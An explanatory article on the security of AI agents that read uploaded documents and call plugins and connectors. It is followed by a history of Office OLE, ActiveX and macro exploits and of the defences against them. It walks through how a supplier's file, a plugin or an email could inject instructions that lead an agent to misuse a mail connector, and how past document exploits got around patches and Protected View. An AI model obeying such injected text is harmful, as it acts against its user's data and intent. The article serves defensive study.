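# Security of AI agents that open documents and call plugins or embedded components

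## What happens when an AI agent opens a document and calls a plugin?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as opening files or sending messages, to complete a user's request. Agents now read Word files, spreadsheets and PDFs, and use plugins to act on what they find. A plugin is third-party software or instructions that someone adds to a host application such as ChatGPT or Claude. This creates a security problem because one stranger may have written the file and another the plugin, and the agent handles both while it has access to the user's mail and documents.

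Microsoft's Object Linking and Embedding (OLE) let Office documents carry other programs' objects long before language models. The new part is the model between the document and the plugin. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a talk by two NVIDIA security specialists, describes a recurring weakness in which untrusted input enters a system, a component that an adversary can manipulate parses it, and the result goes to a tool or plugin for action.

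Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to compare two files and email her the differences. Her company's lawyers drafted the first, contract.docx, and a supplier sent the second, proposal.docx. The work has seven stages: upload, extraction to text, insertion into the model's context, choice of a tool, a script in the code interpreter, a call to a mail connector, and display of the result. The details vary by product, and an agent may repeat the middle stages many times.

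### From the file to the context

When the manager uploads the two files, the host application's own code copies them into its storage. She can upload only files that she has permission to open. The same limit applies when an agent fetches files for her. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can open only the Google files that her account can already access. The upload therefore shows that she had access to the file, but not who wrote it.

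Next, software called the extractor turns the file into the text the model receives. A .docx file is a compressed package that stores the text in one part and the images, comments and any embedded objects in others. The extractor belongs to the host and runs on the host's machines with the host's permissions, but the supplier chose every byte it parses in proposal.docx. This is the first trust boundary in the chain, a point where data or code passes between parties with different authority and someone should check it.

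What the model receives depends on the file's format. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's programming interface extracts only the text from a Word file, without embedded images or charts, but extracts both text and page images from a PDF. From a spreadsheet, it takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary. If the supplier sent the same proposal in all three formats, the model would receive different content each time, and none of the versions would necessarily match what the manager sees on her screen.

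The host then places the text in the context, which is everything the model receives before it produces its next piece of output. Context is limited, and vendors measure it in tokens, which are short chunks of text, such as a word or part of one. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, that product places up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded documents beside the user's prompt and also puts all of the text into a private search index from which the model can retrieve passages. OpenAI warns that these details may change.

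When several files together exceed the limit, the host first divides 55,000 tokens evenly among them, then divides another 55,000 in proportion to what remains of each. If the contract runs to 100,000 tokens and the proposal to 40,000, each gets 27,500 in the first round. The second round is split in the ratio 72,500 to 12,500, so the model receives about 74,400 tokens of the contract and 35,600 of the proposal. The contract would have fit in full on its own. The supplier can therefore reduce how much of the company's own contract the model reads directly just by sending a long file.

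### One sequence of tokens

The context now holds the host's standing instructions, the manager's request, descriptions of the available tools, the contract and the proposal. A human assistant would keep these apart without thinking about it. The model receives them as a single sequence $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability

$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)$$

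that this token comes next. The host's software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again. Hosts do label the parts, with markers for the system's text, the user's text and the output of tools. But those markers are tokens as well. Training can teach a model to give the labelled parts different weight; the formula still has no separate slot for commands.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, centres on the argument that language models don't separate commands from data as databases can. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and for years attackers could type fragments of SQL into a web form and have the database execute them. The remedy was the parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the value for the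 blank separately. The database then treats whatever arrives in the blank as a value, even if it looks exactly like a command. David C writes that a language model has no such separation because there is only ever the "next token".

Suppose the supplier put a sentence in proposal.docx that was meant for the software rather than the manager, and the model acts on it. This is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. It is hard to spot by grammar because ordinary documents also contain instructions. A contract consists largely of them (the supplier shall deliver, the buyer shall notify), and users often want an agent to follow a document's instructions, such as notes on how to complete a form. Whether the model should follow a sentence depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for, but a flat sequence of tokens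 is a poor record of who wrote what.

### Choosing a tool

The agent needs tools to do anything beyond writing an answer. A tool is a function the agent can call, with a name, a description and arguments. Many tools come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The MCP documentation describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and invoke them based on its understanding of the context.

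In the version that OpenAI documents for developers, the host first asks the server for a list of its tools, and the list goes into the context. The model then writes out a call, consisting of a tool's name and the arguments for it. The host sends the call to the server and puts the server's reply into the context too. The tool descriptions are therefore third-party text that the model usually reads before it has called anything. (A developer can postpone loading the individual definitions until the model looks for them, but even then the server's label and general description are there from the start.)

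Plugins can also work without a server. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task; the manager's company might have one for reviewing contracts. Vendors use the word "plugin" differently. Skills, connectors and MCP servers are all plugins in the general sense, but OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* uses the word only for the package that people install, which may contain skills, an MCP server or both. A skill's text enters the context as instructions, and this is legitimate because a skill is meant to instruct the model.

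At this stage the host's code runs and the model reads the whole context. A tool call is still only a few lines of text, so no one's permissions come into play until the next program acts on it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) places the tools and the software running the agent inside the trust boundary and the model outside it, as an untrusted parser of text that an attacker may have written. The paper then separates two decisions that are easy to confuse: which tools the model can call at all, and whether the user authorised this particular call with these values.

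If the software checks only that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form, the agent can become a confused deputy, which is a program that someone gets to use its legitimate authority on their behalf when they lack that authority themselves. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three kits for building agents (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) and found that all three make these checks by default, but none reliably checks whether the call is authorized. The audit covers default settings in published code, and a company that builds on one of these kits can add the missing check.

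### The script

In this example, the agent writes a short program to line up the clauses in the two texts and list the changes, though it could compare them by reading alone. It runs the program in a code interpreter, an environment for running programs the model has written. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* runs Python programs on a virtual machine, and the host automatically copies any files in the model's input to that machine. The program can therefore open the original proposal.docx, including everything the extractor left out.

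The model writes this code, which runs on a machine supplied by the host, and a person need not have read it first. The code has the permissions of its sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. At least when the vendor hosts the machine, the sandbox does not contain the manager's mailbox or the other files on her laptop. Network access depends on how the sandbox is configured. *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (Willison, 2026) reports from experiments in January that code there had no general outbound internet access and could obtain software packages only through internal proxies. For the containers that OpenAI hosts for developers, by contrast, the developer's organisation lists the permitted domains, and each request can narrow that list.

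When the script finishes, its output goes back into the context. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, write this step as

$$H_{t+1} = H_t \cdot (\text{tool}, o_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the conversation so far, $o_t$ is whatever the tool returned, and the dot means that the host simply appends one to the other. Their model of an agent has no check between the return of a result and the next decision. If the script prints a paragraph of the supplier's proposal, that paragraph enters the context a second time, now under the label of a tool result.

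### The mail connector and the display

A connector is a plugin that links the agent to an external account. The manager must have linked hers beforehand. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* notes that each user does this individually, even after an administrator has added a custom app for the whole company. The link is usually made through OAuth, a standard that lets her give software a token with stated powers ("scopes") without sharing her password. The scopes determine which tools are available, but they can allow more than a tool needs. For example, OpenAI lists Gmail tools for its older built-in connector that search and read messages, and all of them except the one that fetches her profile require a scope named "gmail.modify".

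Claude's Gmail connector can send, reply and forward. By default, Claude asks the user before each of these actions, but in an automatic mode it may go ahead without asking. Once the call goes through, the connector's code reads the arguments the model has written (recipient, subject, body) and uses the manager's permissions, so the mail system treats the message as hers. She asked the agent to email *her*, but a token that permits sending does not normally limit who can receive the message. That restriction may exist only as a word in the model's context, alongside everything the supplier wrote.

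A plugin's maker typically runs the MCP server on its own infrastructure, so the connector's code runs apart from the host and outside the code interpreter's sandbox. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* notes that such code has no network restrictions beyond those of its hosting environment.

Finally, the host displays the result in the manager's browser or desktop application. The model generates the text, the host's code renders it, and her device sends the requests for anything the page loads. A plugin may also return its own interface, such as a table of clauses that she can sort. This is an embedded component, meaning code or an interface that a document or conversation causes the host application to load. ChatGPT runs the component in an isolated frame, under a policy that limits which addresses it can contact. If the component embeds a full page from the plugin maker's site, that page follows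 the site's own policy. OpenAI notes that the component's lists of permitted addresses do not restrict requests made inside the embedded page.

### Three attackers

The attacker in this example could be any of three different people. The first controls only proposal.docx. The second controls a plugin, here the mail connector. The third controls neither, but wrote an email that the mail connector, working as intended, fetches from the manager's inbox.

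| Stage | Controls only the file | Controls the mail plugin | Controls an email the plugin returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Supplies the file | No access | No access |
| Extraction | Directly: the extractor parses the attacker's bytes | No access, unless the plugin opens files | No access, unless the agent opens an attachment |
| Context | The extracted text | Tool descriptions, results, any skill text | The email's text, once the agent reads it |
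| Tool choice | Through the model | Through the model | Through the model, in later steps |
| Script | Through the model, and directly if the script opens the file | Through the model, and directly if a skill brings scripts | Through the model, in later steps |
| Mail call | Through the arguments | Directly: the attacker's own code handles the call | Through the arguments of later calls |
| Display | Through the answer | Through the answer, and directly through its own interface | Through the answer |

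The first attacker "controls content, not code", as Mellafe Zuvic puts it. Once that content enters the model's context, the attack depends on the model being fooled by it. The extractor and the script are exceptions because they are ordinary software that opens the file itself, so the attacker can look for a parsing bug in them without having to persuade a model.

An attacker who controls the mail plugin has less need to persuade the agent. If the manager emails the comparison through the plugin, its text passes through the attacker's server as a normal part of sending. The attacker also writes the tool definitions and can use them to request more than the task needs. OpenAI warns that a malicious server can exfiltrate (transfer without authorization) sensitive data from anything that enters the model's context. The attacker can also change the server's behaviour after installation. However,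 the attacker must first get the plugin installed, and a mail plugin ordinarily has no part in extraction. Other plugins can have a part in it, since OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* lists extensions that open or edit files among the things a plugin may contain.

The third attacker is the easiest to overlook, because every component works as intended. In the manager's original request, the connector only sends a message and returns a confirmation, so an outsider can't use it to influence the agent. But if the agent first searches her mailbox to see which clauses the supplier has already accepted, anyone who knows her address can put text into the context, even though she uploaded nothing from them and installed nothing they wrote. Once the agent reads their message, they can influence every later step, including the call that sends mail.

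Zhao and colleagues instead group text by how it arrives, as web and local content, MCP tools or skill files. This puts the supplier's file and the stranger's email in the same class, which is reasonable for prompt injection alone. But it omits a difference between them, since an extractor and a script also process the uploaded file as raw bytes, whereas the body of an email usually reaches the agent as text. The roles can also overlap. The supplier who sent proposal.docx can email the manager too, and an attacker who emails an attachment becomes the first kind of attacker as soon as the agent opens it.

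An attacker who can reach a stage of this process may still fail to affect it. In *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of attack scenarios built on ten open-source agent applications, success depends on how the agent interprets the content and what controls its environment enforces. The model may ignore the sentence the supplier planted, or it may write the call the supplier wanted, only for the mail system to refuse it.

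## Why did documents with embedded components become a way to run hostile code?

A Word document can contain embedded objects that Word loads extra code to handle. If the supplier in the earlier example put a live price table into proposal.docx, Word would load a component that let the manager edit the table without leaving Word. The document identifies the component, so whoever writes the document can choose which components Word tries to load on the reader's machine, and also supplies the data they process. Attackers have exploited this for more than a decade, sometimes through programming errors in the components and sometimes by using components that worked as intended.

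### How Office loads an embedded object

OLE, the technology behind the live table, is built on the Component Object Model (COM), a general Windows system that lets one program use parts of another. Each registered COM component has an identifying number, called a class identifier (CLSID). The Windows registry links each CLSID to a library, a file of code that programs can load when they need it. An OLE component is a COM component with extra functions for working inside a document.

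*Be Careful of What You Embed*, a paper by Tian, Dong and colleagues from the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, divides the loading of an object into three steps. First, Word reads the CLSID from the document. Second, it passes the CLSID to the Windows function CoCreateInstance, which finds the matching library, loads it into Word's own process and runs its start-up code. Third, Word calls the component's IPersistStorage::Load function, which gives the component access to the data the document holds for the object.

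The document stores that data in a kind of internal file system, where "storages" act as folders and "streams" act as files. Word manages the outermost storage, but each component defines the format of its own streams. Word can therefore find the price table's data and pass it to the component, but it can't check whether the data is well formed.

A process is a running program with its own memory. A library loaded into Word's process shares that memory and has the user's permissions. If the supplier's data triggers an error in the table component, the error happens inside Word.

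*Attacking Interoperability*, a 2015 talk by Li and Sun of Intel Security, argues that the order of these steps is a design problem. Windows cannot tell whether a component offers the OLE functions until it has loaded the component's library, and by then the library's start-up code has run. The library stays loaded even if the component turns out not to be an OLE component. At the time, a default copy of Windows had hundreds of OLE components but thousands of libraries with a CLSID. Internet Explorer 11, by contrast, checked a list of approved CLSIDs before loading any embedded component.

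Even a library without bugs can be useful to an attacker. Windows normally loads code at unpredictable memory addresses, which makes memory errors harder to exploit, but some older libraries always loaded at the same address. Li and Sun describe a 2014 attack on a flaw in how Word handled the RTF format. The flaw was unrelated to OLE, and the attackers used an OLE object only to load one of these older libraries into the process. Office 2013 and later versions prevented this by forcing every library to load at an unpredictable address.

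### Three classes of flaw

Tian and colleagues reviewed 21 earlier OLE vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, the identifiers in a public catalogue of software flaws. They sorted the vulnerabilities by the point in the loading sequence where each one occurred.

Three of the 21 involved components that nobody had designed for use in documents. In CVE-2015-1770, the component was the Office library OSF.DLL. It had a CLSID, so a document could name it, and CoCreateInstance would load it as if it were an OLE component. The library then created an object in memory but left some of its fields unset, and the program used whatever value was in one of those fields. Loading the library was enough to cause an exploitable crash, without any malformed data.

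Another 11 came from libraries that Windows loaded from unsafe locations. A program sometimes loads a library by name, without a full path, and Windows then searches a fixed series of folders. One of these is the current working folder, which can be the folder that holds the document. An attacker who can place a library there under the expected name gets it loaded into Word. Li and Sun had reported a flaw of this kind, CVE-2015-2369, which Microsoft fixed in July 2015. The main example in the 2025 paper is CVE-2023-35343, which the researchers discovered themselves and which is not among the earlier 21. A location component in Windows requested a library that does not exist on Windows Server 2019 and 2022, so the search never found a legitimate copy. The attack requires a second file beside the document, which a plain email attachment wouldn't provide.

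The remaining seven were errors in how a component parsed its stored data. The best known is CVE-2017-11882, in the Equation Editor that older versions of Office used for mathematical formulas. The editor copied a font name from the document without checking its length, so an overlong name could overwrite memory that controlled what the program did next. Design Science developed the editor, Microsoft later maintained it, and the error in its 2000 build went unnoticed for 17 years. Office had long had a newer equation editor, but it kept the old one so that people could still open old formulas, and an attacker's document could use it just as easily.

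Equation Editor fits awkwardly with the paper's focus on components that run inside the host's process, because it ran in a separate one. This kept its errors out of Word's memory but didn't make users safer, because the editor still ran on their machines and lacked two standard Windows protections against memory errors. *Threat Brief*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that some defensive tools protected only the Office processes by default, not the editor. Microsoft removed the editor in January 2018.

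### OLExplore and chunk-by-chunk fuzzing

Tian and colleagues built OLExplore to find out how many such flaws remained. It identifies the OLE components among all the COM components registered on a machine. For each one, it creates a small test document so that Office loads the component without anyone clicking through menus. It records which libraries Windows looks for and where, and monitors memory for errors.

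Parsing errors are harder to find because each component has its own, mostly undocumented, data format. Testers usually look for such errors by fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs and watching for failures. But OLE components read their data in small chunks and check many of them before continuing, so a randomly altered file usually fails the first check and the later code never runs.

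OLExplore intercepts each read and alters only the chunk the component is about to receive. If the altered chunk makes the component run code it has not run before, the tool saves that chunk along with all the earlier ones. Later attempts replay the saved chunks and start altering at the next one. The paper calls this micro-snapshot fuzzing, although the "snapshot" is only a list of chunks, not a copy of the program's memory. Replaying the list works because the tested components read their data in order.

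A simple calculation shows why saving progress matters. Suppose a component makes $k$ independent checks, and a random chunk passes each with probability $p$. The expected number of attempts is

$$\frac{1}{p^k} \quad\text{if one attempt must pass every check, and}\quad \frac{k}{p} \quad\text{if the tool keeps each success.}$$

One data structure in Equation Editor has seven checksum fields. If a random chunk passed each check one time in 256, the first method would need about $7 \times 10^{16}$ attempts and the second about 1,800. At a few hundred attempts per second, that is the difference between millions of years and several seconds. (The figure of 256 is only an illustration; real checks can be much stricter or looser.)

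On Windows 10 the researchers counted 7,361 COM components, and they identified 257 OLE components. They found 26 vulnerabilities in all, and 17 received CVE numbers. The total of 18 that could let an attacker run code includes one that Microsoft confirmed but that has no CVE number. The paper's list of findings gives this breakdown:

| Class of flaw | Earlier CVEs reviewed | New vulnerabilities | New ones with a CVE number | New ones that could run an attacker's code |
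|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component not meant for OLE | 3 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Library loaded from an unsafe location | 11 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Error in parsing stored data | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Components never meant for documents (first row) made up the smallest class of known flaws and the largest class of new ones. According to Tian and colleagues, Office checks whether a component is suitable for OLE before loading it, so these 13 flaws are evidence that the checks were inadequate eight years after Li and Sun's talk. The new parsing errors were less serious, since six of the seven could only crash the program.

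Only the new fuzzing method found four of those seven, which random changes to the whole of the stored data missed. The new method both changes the data chunk by chunk and uses feedback about which code has run, so this comparison doesn't show how much each technique contributed. A separate 2,500-minute test on one Windows library helps to separate their effects. Random changes reached 1,239 blocks of code, adding feedback raised that to 1,639, and adding chunk-by-chunk changes raised it to 1,695. The tool also slowed from 375 runs per second to 107. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the final gain in coverage was small, though they report a clearer advantage early in the test.

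The researchers also compared OLExplore with WinAFL and WINNIE, two general fuzzers for Windows programs. In 24 hours, OLExplore produced 40 crashes, 26 of which they confirmed as bugs, while WinAFL produced one crash and WINNIE none. This result is hard to interpret because 26 is also the total number of bugs the team reported to Microsoft in batches from October 2021 to late 2023, and that total includes six unsafe-loading flaws, which the tool normally detects from file searches rather than crashes.

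More than half of the crashes in two samples were false positives, and someone had to examine them to find that out. On one version of Windows 10, 12 crashes led to five CVEs, and the other seven came from null pointers, where a program tries to use an empty address and stops. On Windows Server 2022, null pointers caused eight of 13 crashes. The researchers count these crashes as false positives because current Windows and Office protections make them very hard to exploit.

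The historical sample also has problems. Tian and colleagues write that the 21 earlier flaws make up about 43% of the CVEs targeting Office, but they never list the 21. The percentages in their chart of Office flaws all fit a total of 37, which would make the OLE share 16, not 21. The 21 also include only flaws that people had found and published, and the very different distribution of the new discoveries suggests that these were a poor guide to what remained. The new discoveries are biased too, because the team concentrated on Microsoft's own components, reasoning that attackers can expect to find them on most machines. The results are therefore weak evidence about components that other companies install.

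### Actions and links

OLExplore tests only what happens when Office loads an embedded object. A document can also make a loaded object perform an action, known in OLE as a verb. The user normally triggers a verb by double-clicking the object, but a PowerPoint animation can automatically trigger whichever verb the document specifies.

This mechanism led to CVE-2014-4114, often called Sandworm. Microsoft's bulletin of 14 October 2014 reported limited, targeted attacks with PowerPoint files (Microsoft, 2014), and McAfee's *Bypassing Microsoft’s Patch for the Sandworm Zero Day, the Root Cause* names NATO among the targets. The flaw was in Packager, a Windows component that lets a document carry another file of any type. Packager wrote the embedded file to a temporary folder. Some verbs then made Packager run a command from the file's right-click menu, and for certain file types such a command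 installs software. The flaw involved no memory error, so the Windows protections against memory errors did not stop the attack.

Microsoft's first patch was incomplete. McAfee's *Bypassing Microsoft’s Patch for the Sandworm Zero Day* compared Packager before and after the patch and found that the new version marked the file as coming from the internet. Windows warns users before it executes a marked file, but it gave no warning for other menu commands, such as opening the file for editing, and those commands can also start programs.

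McAfee reported a bypass to Microsoft three days after the patch came out. McAfee's demonstration worked only if the victim had a certain Python development tool installed. The attackers' own new files bypassed the patch only partly, because users with standard accounts still saw a permission prompt. Microsoft first described the remaining flaw, CVE-2014-6352, in an advisory on 21 October, and announced a replacement patch on 11 November in a second bulletin (Microsoft, 2014). In McAfee's tests, the second patch stopped the verb from running code but still let Packager write files to the temporary folder. Li and Sun listed that behaviour as unpatched the following year.

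Linked objects pose a different problem. A document contains an embedded object's data but only a reference to a linked object's data, which is stored elsewhere. *Moniker Magic*, a 2017 talk by Li and Sun, explains how this led to CVE-2017-0199. Office used a Windows component called a moniker to find the linked data. If the reference was a web address, the moniker downloaded the data and chose a program to open it, using clues such as the file extension and the content type declared by the server. When the server sent an HTML application, a type of file that can contain scripts, Windows started the program for HTML applications, which ran the scripts.

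When a document contains an embedded object, the document determines which component is used. Here the choice also depended on a server that the attacker controlled, so someone who inspected the document beforehand would have found an address but not the script. The attack didn't require a parsing error in any component. The moniker fetched a file and opened it with the registered program, which is reasonable for a spreadsheet but dangerous when the file is a script.

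The CVE number in fact covers two flaws. An outside researcher reported the one above in October 2016, and Haifei Li reported the other in January 2017. In Li's case, a PowerPoint animation activated a different moniker that fetches and runs scripts itself, so Windows did not need to choose another program. Attackers were using the first flaw by late January, and Microsoft patched both on 11 April. (Neither attack worked in Protected View, the restricted mode in which Office opens files from the internet.)

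Li and Sun examined the patch on Windows 7 with Office 2010. It let any application refuse to create particular components, but Office used this to block only two, the HTML applications component and the script moniker. They agreed that this stopped both attacks. But documents could still activate every other moniker and component, including any added by software the user installed later. Their worry seems to have been justified. Tian and colleagues connect another 2017 flaw, CVE-2017-8570, with the same mechanism and conclude from later cases that many unsafe monikers remain unidentified.

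Attackers have nonetheless had less success with Office files in recent years. Tian and colleagues' timeline of exploited Office flaws has eight entries for 2017 and one for 2023. They attribute the decline to Microsoft's patches and the removal of old features, such as Equation Editor and Flash support. Related weaknesses still appear elsewhere in Windows. Akamai describes one that involved shortcut files, CVE-2026-21510, which Microsoft fixed in February 2026. A shortcut could contain the CLSID of the Control Panel and the location of a remote library, and Windows would load that library without its usual checks on files from the internet.

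### Superware

Tian and colleagues regard Office, WeChat and Alipay as examples of what they call "superware", meaning host applications that can load an open-ended list of modules. They say three features make such software vulnerable. Modules may come from third parties but share memory with the host and each other. The user's input determines which modules the host loads. That input may also contain data that only a module can interpret, so the host can do little to check it.

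On this view, a Word document is "more like an interpreted script than just static data". A script is a list of instructions that another program carries out, and a document with OLE objects can similarly make Office load a component, give it data and perform an action. The comparison is imperfect because a document can only use components already on the machine, unless a flaw such as CVE-2017-0199 lets it bring in code from elsewhere. But it explains why advice to distrust programs but open documents freely worked badly for Office files.

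The evidence for the general account comes almost entirely from Office. The researchers did not test WeChat or Alipay, and they say adapting OLExplore to such applications would take manual reverse engineering. The three features also don't always occur together. All 26 new vulnerabilities were in Microsoft software, so a module doesn't have to come from a third party to be dangerous. Equation Editor began as another company's product, but it did not share Word's memory.

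An AI agent has some of these features. A bug in a connector that runs on its maker's server can't corrupt the host's memory the way a faulty OLE library could corrupt Word's, because the connector and the host share no memory. The other two features apply in a changed form, since document text can influence which tool the agent calls and the host may be unable to judge that call. The link between the file and the code is much looser than in Office, where a CLSID identifies one component exactly. A sentence in a document only makes the model more or less likely to call a particular tool. That makes an attack less reliable, but it also makes the file harder to screen, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways, whereas Microsoft could block the script moniker by its CLSID.

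## How did earlier software contain documents and plugins, and where did that fail?

Blocking a component by its CLSID only works once someone knows the component is dangerous. For example, CVE-2012-0158 was a 2012 flaw in MSCOMCTL.OCX, a library of ActiveX controls that came with every 32-bit version of Office. ActiveX controls are COM components, such as buttons and lists, that a document or web page can embed. Attackers were already using the flaw in a small number of targeted attacks when Microsoft released the patch.

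Microsoft's *MS12-027* gave administrators two further defences. They could disable every ActiveX control in documents, but this would also break legitimate files, such as a spreadsheet in which people pick values from a list. They could also set a "kill bit", a registry entry that stops Office from loading the control with a given class identifier (CLSID). Documents that embed the blocked control still open, but without it.

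Office 2010 also had a defence that did not require knowing about the flaw. It opened files from the internet in Protected View, a restricted mode where ActiveX controls do not load, so the attack could not run until the victim clicked "Enable Editing". This defence works only if Office can tell which files came from the internet.

### The Mark of the Web

When a browser or mail program saves a file from the internet, Windows attaches a label called the Mark of the Web. The label is stored beside the file's contents and includes a zone number, such as 3 for the internet or 1 for the local intranet. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Windows by default marks only files from the internet and restricted sites.

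The mark records how a file arrived, not who wrote it. If the purchasing manager downloads proposal.docx from her email, the file has the mark. The same file has no mark if a colleague has put it in the company's SharePoint folder and she opens it with "Open in Desktop App", or if the OneDrive sync program has downloaded it to her laptop. The mark also requires NTFS, the usual Windows file system, so a copy on a memory stick formatted as FAT32 can't have it.

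Repackaging can remove the mark too. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) explains that a downloaded archive or disk image had the mark, but the document inside it did not. The program that unpacks the file determines whether the document inherits the mark. Attackers can therefore choose the packaging format that loses the mark most reliably.

### Protected View

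Protected View is a read-only sandbox. According to Microsoft's *Set up a safe environment to open files by using Protected View*, users can read a file and copy its contents but can't edit, save or print it, and macros, ActiveX controls, database connections and hyperlinks don't work. Office uses Protected View for files that carry the mark, and also for files that fail a check of their structure or come from a folder that Office considers unsafe.

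Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Protected View disables add-ins, which are extra programs that users install in Office. The guide for Office 2016 lists them among the disabled content, while *What is Protected View?* warns that they may run but not work as expected.

The larger problem is that ordinary work requires people to leave the sandbox. A manager who has to mark up a contract must click "Enable Editing" even if she has no idea whether the file is safe. That click also makes the file a trusted document, so it normally opens outside Protected View the next time. If the file is in another person's OneDrive, she can choose to trust that person's documents, which covers everything they later share from there.

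Both weaknesses mattered in attacks on CVE-2021-40444, a flaw in MSHTML, the Internet Explorer display engine that Office also used for web content. The attackers' Word document referred to an OLE object on their server, and content from that server caused MSHTML to load a malicious ActiveX control. Microsoft's *Analyzing attacks that exploit the MSHTML CVE-2021-40444 vulnerability* (2021) reports fewer than ten attacks in August 2021, probably starting with emails that posed as contracts and legal agreements. If the document had the Mark of the Web, Protected View blocked the attack until the user left that mode. Without the mark, the attack ran as soon as the document opened.

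CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions, advised that Protected View prevented the attack by default. ThreatDown's *Windows MSHTML zero-day actively exploited, mitigations required* was more pessimistic, noting that users do click "Enable Editing" and that the mark can disappear when another program unzips a file. It also reported that the researcher Will Dormann had reproduced the attack with an RTF file, in a setting Protected View did not cover. These points are compatible with CERT-EU's advice, which addressed the attack as it stood and not how attackers could vary it.

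Microsoft published an advisory on 7 September, someone publicly released a sample of the attack the next day, and attempts rose within 24 hours. An optional Windows rule that stopped Office from starting other programs blocked the observed technique without relying on the label or the user's judgement, but only for customers who had turned it on.

### Blocking macros from the internet

Macros are small programs stored in an Office file. Most use Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), and Excel also supports an older kind called XL4. Before 2022, Office normally disabled macros in a downloaded file but displayed an "Enable Content" button. Microsoft linked the lasting appeal of macro malware to how likely victims were to enable it, since attackers had become better at persuading people to ignore the warning.

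In 2022 Microsoft removed the button that enabled VBA macros in marked files. Office now runs them if the file is in a trusted location or a trusted publisher has signed them. Otherwise, it follows the organisation's policy or, if there is none, blocks the macros unless the user had enabled them in that file before the change. Users can still open the file's properties and tick "Unblock", which deletes the mark. The change applies only to Office on Windows.

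Two security companies measured what attackers did next. Proofpoint counts campaigns, which are groups of related malicious emails that its analysts examined. IBM (2024) reports its X-Force security team's data on email volumes.

| What changed | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns with macro attachments | October 2021 to June 2022 | Down about 66% | Proofpoint |
| Campaigns with container or shortcut files | October 2021 to June 2022 | Up nearly 175% | Proofpoint |
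| Spam with malicious VBA documents | 2023 against 2022 | Down 93% | IBM |

Proofpoint's figures do not show the effect of the block alone. Microsoft started a preview on 12 April 2022, but the block did not reach Office's main update channel until 27 July, after Proofpoint's period had ended. Microsoft had announced restrictions on XL4 macros in October 2021 and on VBA macros in February 2022, so some attackers may have switched methods early. The monthly counts were also small enough that a single group could affect the trend. Computer Weekly reported just under 70 VBA campaigns in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022, and the operators of the Emotet malware caused a spike in XL4 macros in March 2022.

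The later evidence is stronger. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) found that macro campaigns fell by nearly 66% over all of 2022 and had almost disappeared by early 2023. IBM's separate data show a similar decline.

Attackers moved to disk images and shortcut files, but these worked well for only a short time. By 2023, ISO disk images made up just 3% of the archives and containers that IBM saw delivering malware, probably because few people email disk images for legitimate reasons, so filters could treat them as suspicious. Several groups then tried attachments for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, but these faded after about three months as Microsoft moved to block dangerous files inside them. Many attackers settled on links, either in the email itself or in an attached PDF, which companies can't simply block because their staff need links every day. Proofpoint found that no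 single reliable technique had replaced macros across the criminal groups it followed.

### Disabling ActiveX, and the 2026 bypass

Microsoft took longer to disable ActiveX by default. University of Toronto's *ActiveX will be disabled by default in Microsoft Office Apps* (2024) describes Office's change from prompting the user to disabling all controls without notification. The change applied to Office 2024 from October 2024 and to Microsoft 365 from April 2025, some 13 years after MS12-027. Patel's *ActiveX disabled by default in Microsoft 365* (2025) explains that ActiveX's "deep access to system resources" increased security risks. Microsoft notes that, under the new default, users can't create ActiveX objects or interact with existing ones.

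Office also has general protections against vulnerable OLE components, and in January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that attackers had bypassed them. *MSRC_CVE-2026-21509* (2026) classifies the cause as "reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision", meaning that Office relied on information an attacker could influence when it decided whether to apply a protection. The advisory does not identify that information. The victim had to open a malicious file, and viewing it in the preview pane was not enough.

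Microsoft had already detected attacks using the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 26 January, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the national vulnerability database. CISA gave government organisations until 16 February to deal with it. Updates were available for all affected versions of Office. The case suggests that protections that inspect a document to determine how far to trust it can fail, because the document's author may control part of what they inspect.

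### Browser plugins

Browsers started from a similar position to Office. In 1995 Netscape introduced a plugin interface later known as NPAPI. A web page specified a type of content, such as a Flash animation, and the browser loaded the matching plugin into its own process. The plugin was native code, which runs directly on the computer, with all the user's rights. An attacker's page could therefore target a bug in any plugin the visitor had installed.

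Google's Chrome browser, launched in 2008, ran plugins in separate processes, so a plugin crash no longer brought down the whole browser. But Chrome did not sandbox these processes by default, because existing plugins expected full access to the computer. An attacker who took over a plugin could still read the user's files.

Confining plugins effectively required their makers to change the software. Google designed a new plugin interface called Pepper, Adobe adapted Flash to it, and in 2012 Chrome on Windows began running that version of Flash in a strong sandbox. An attacker with a Flash exploit then usually needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

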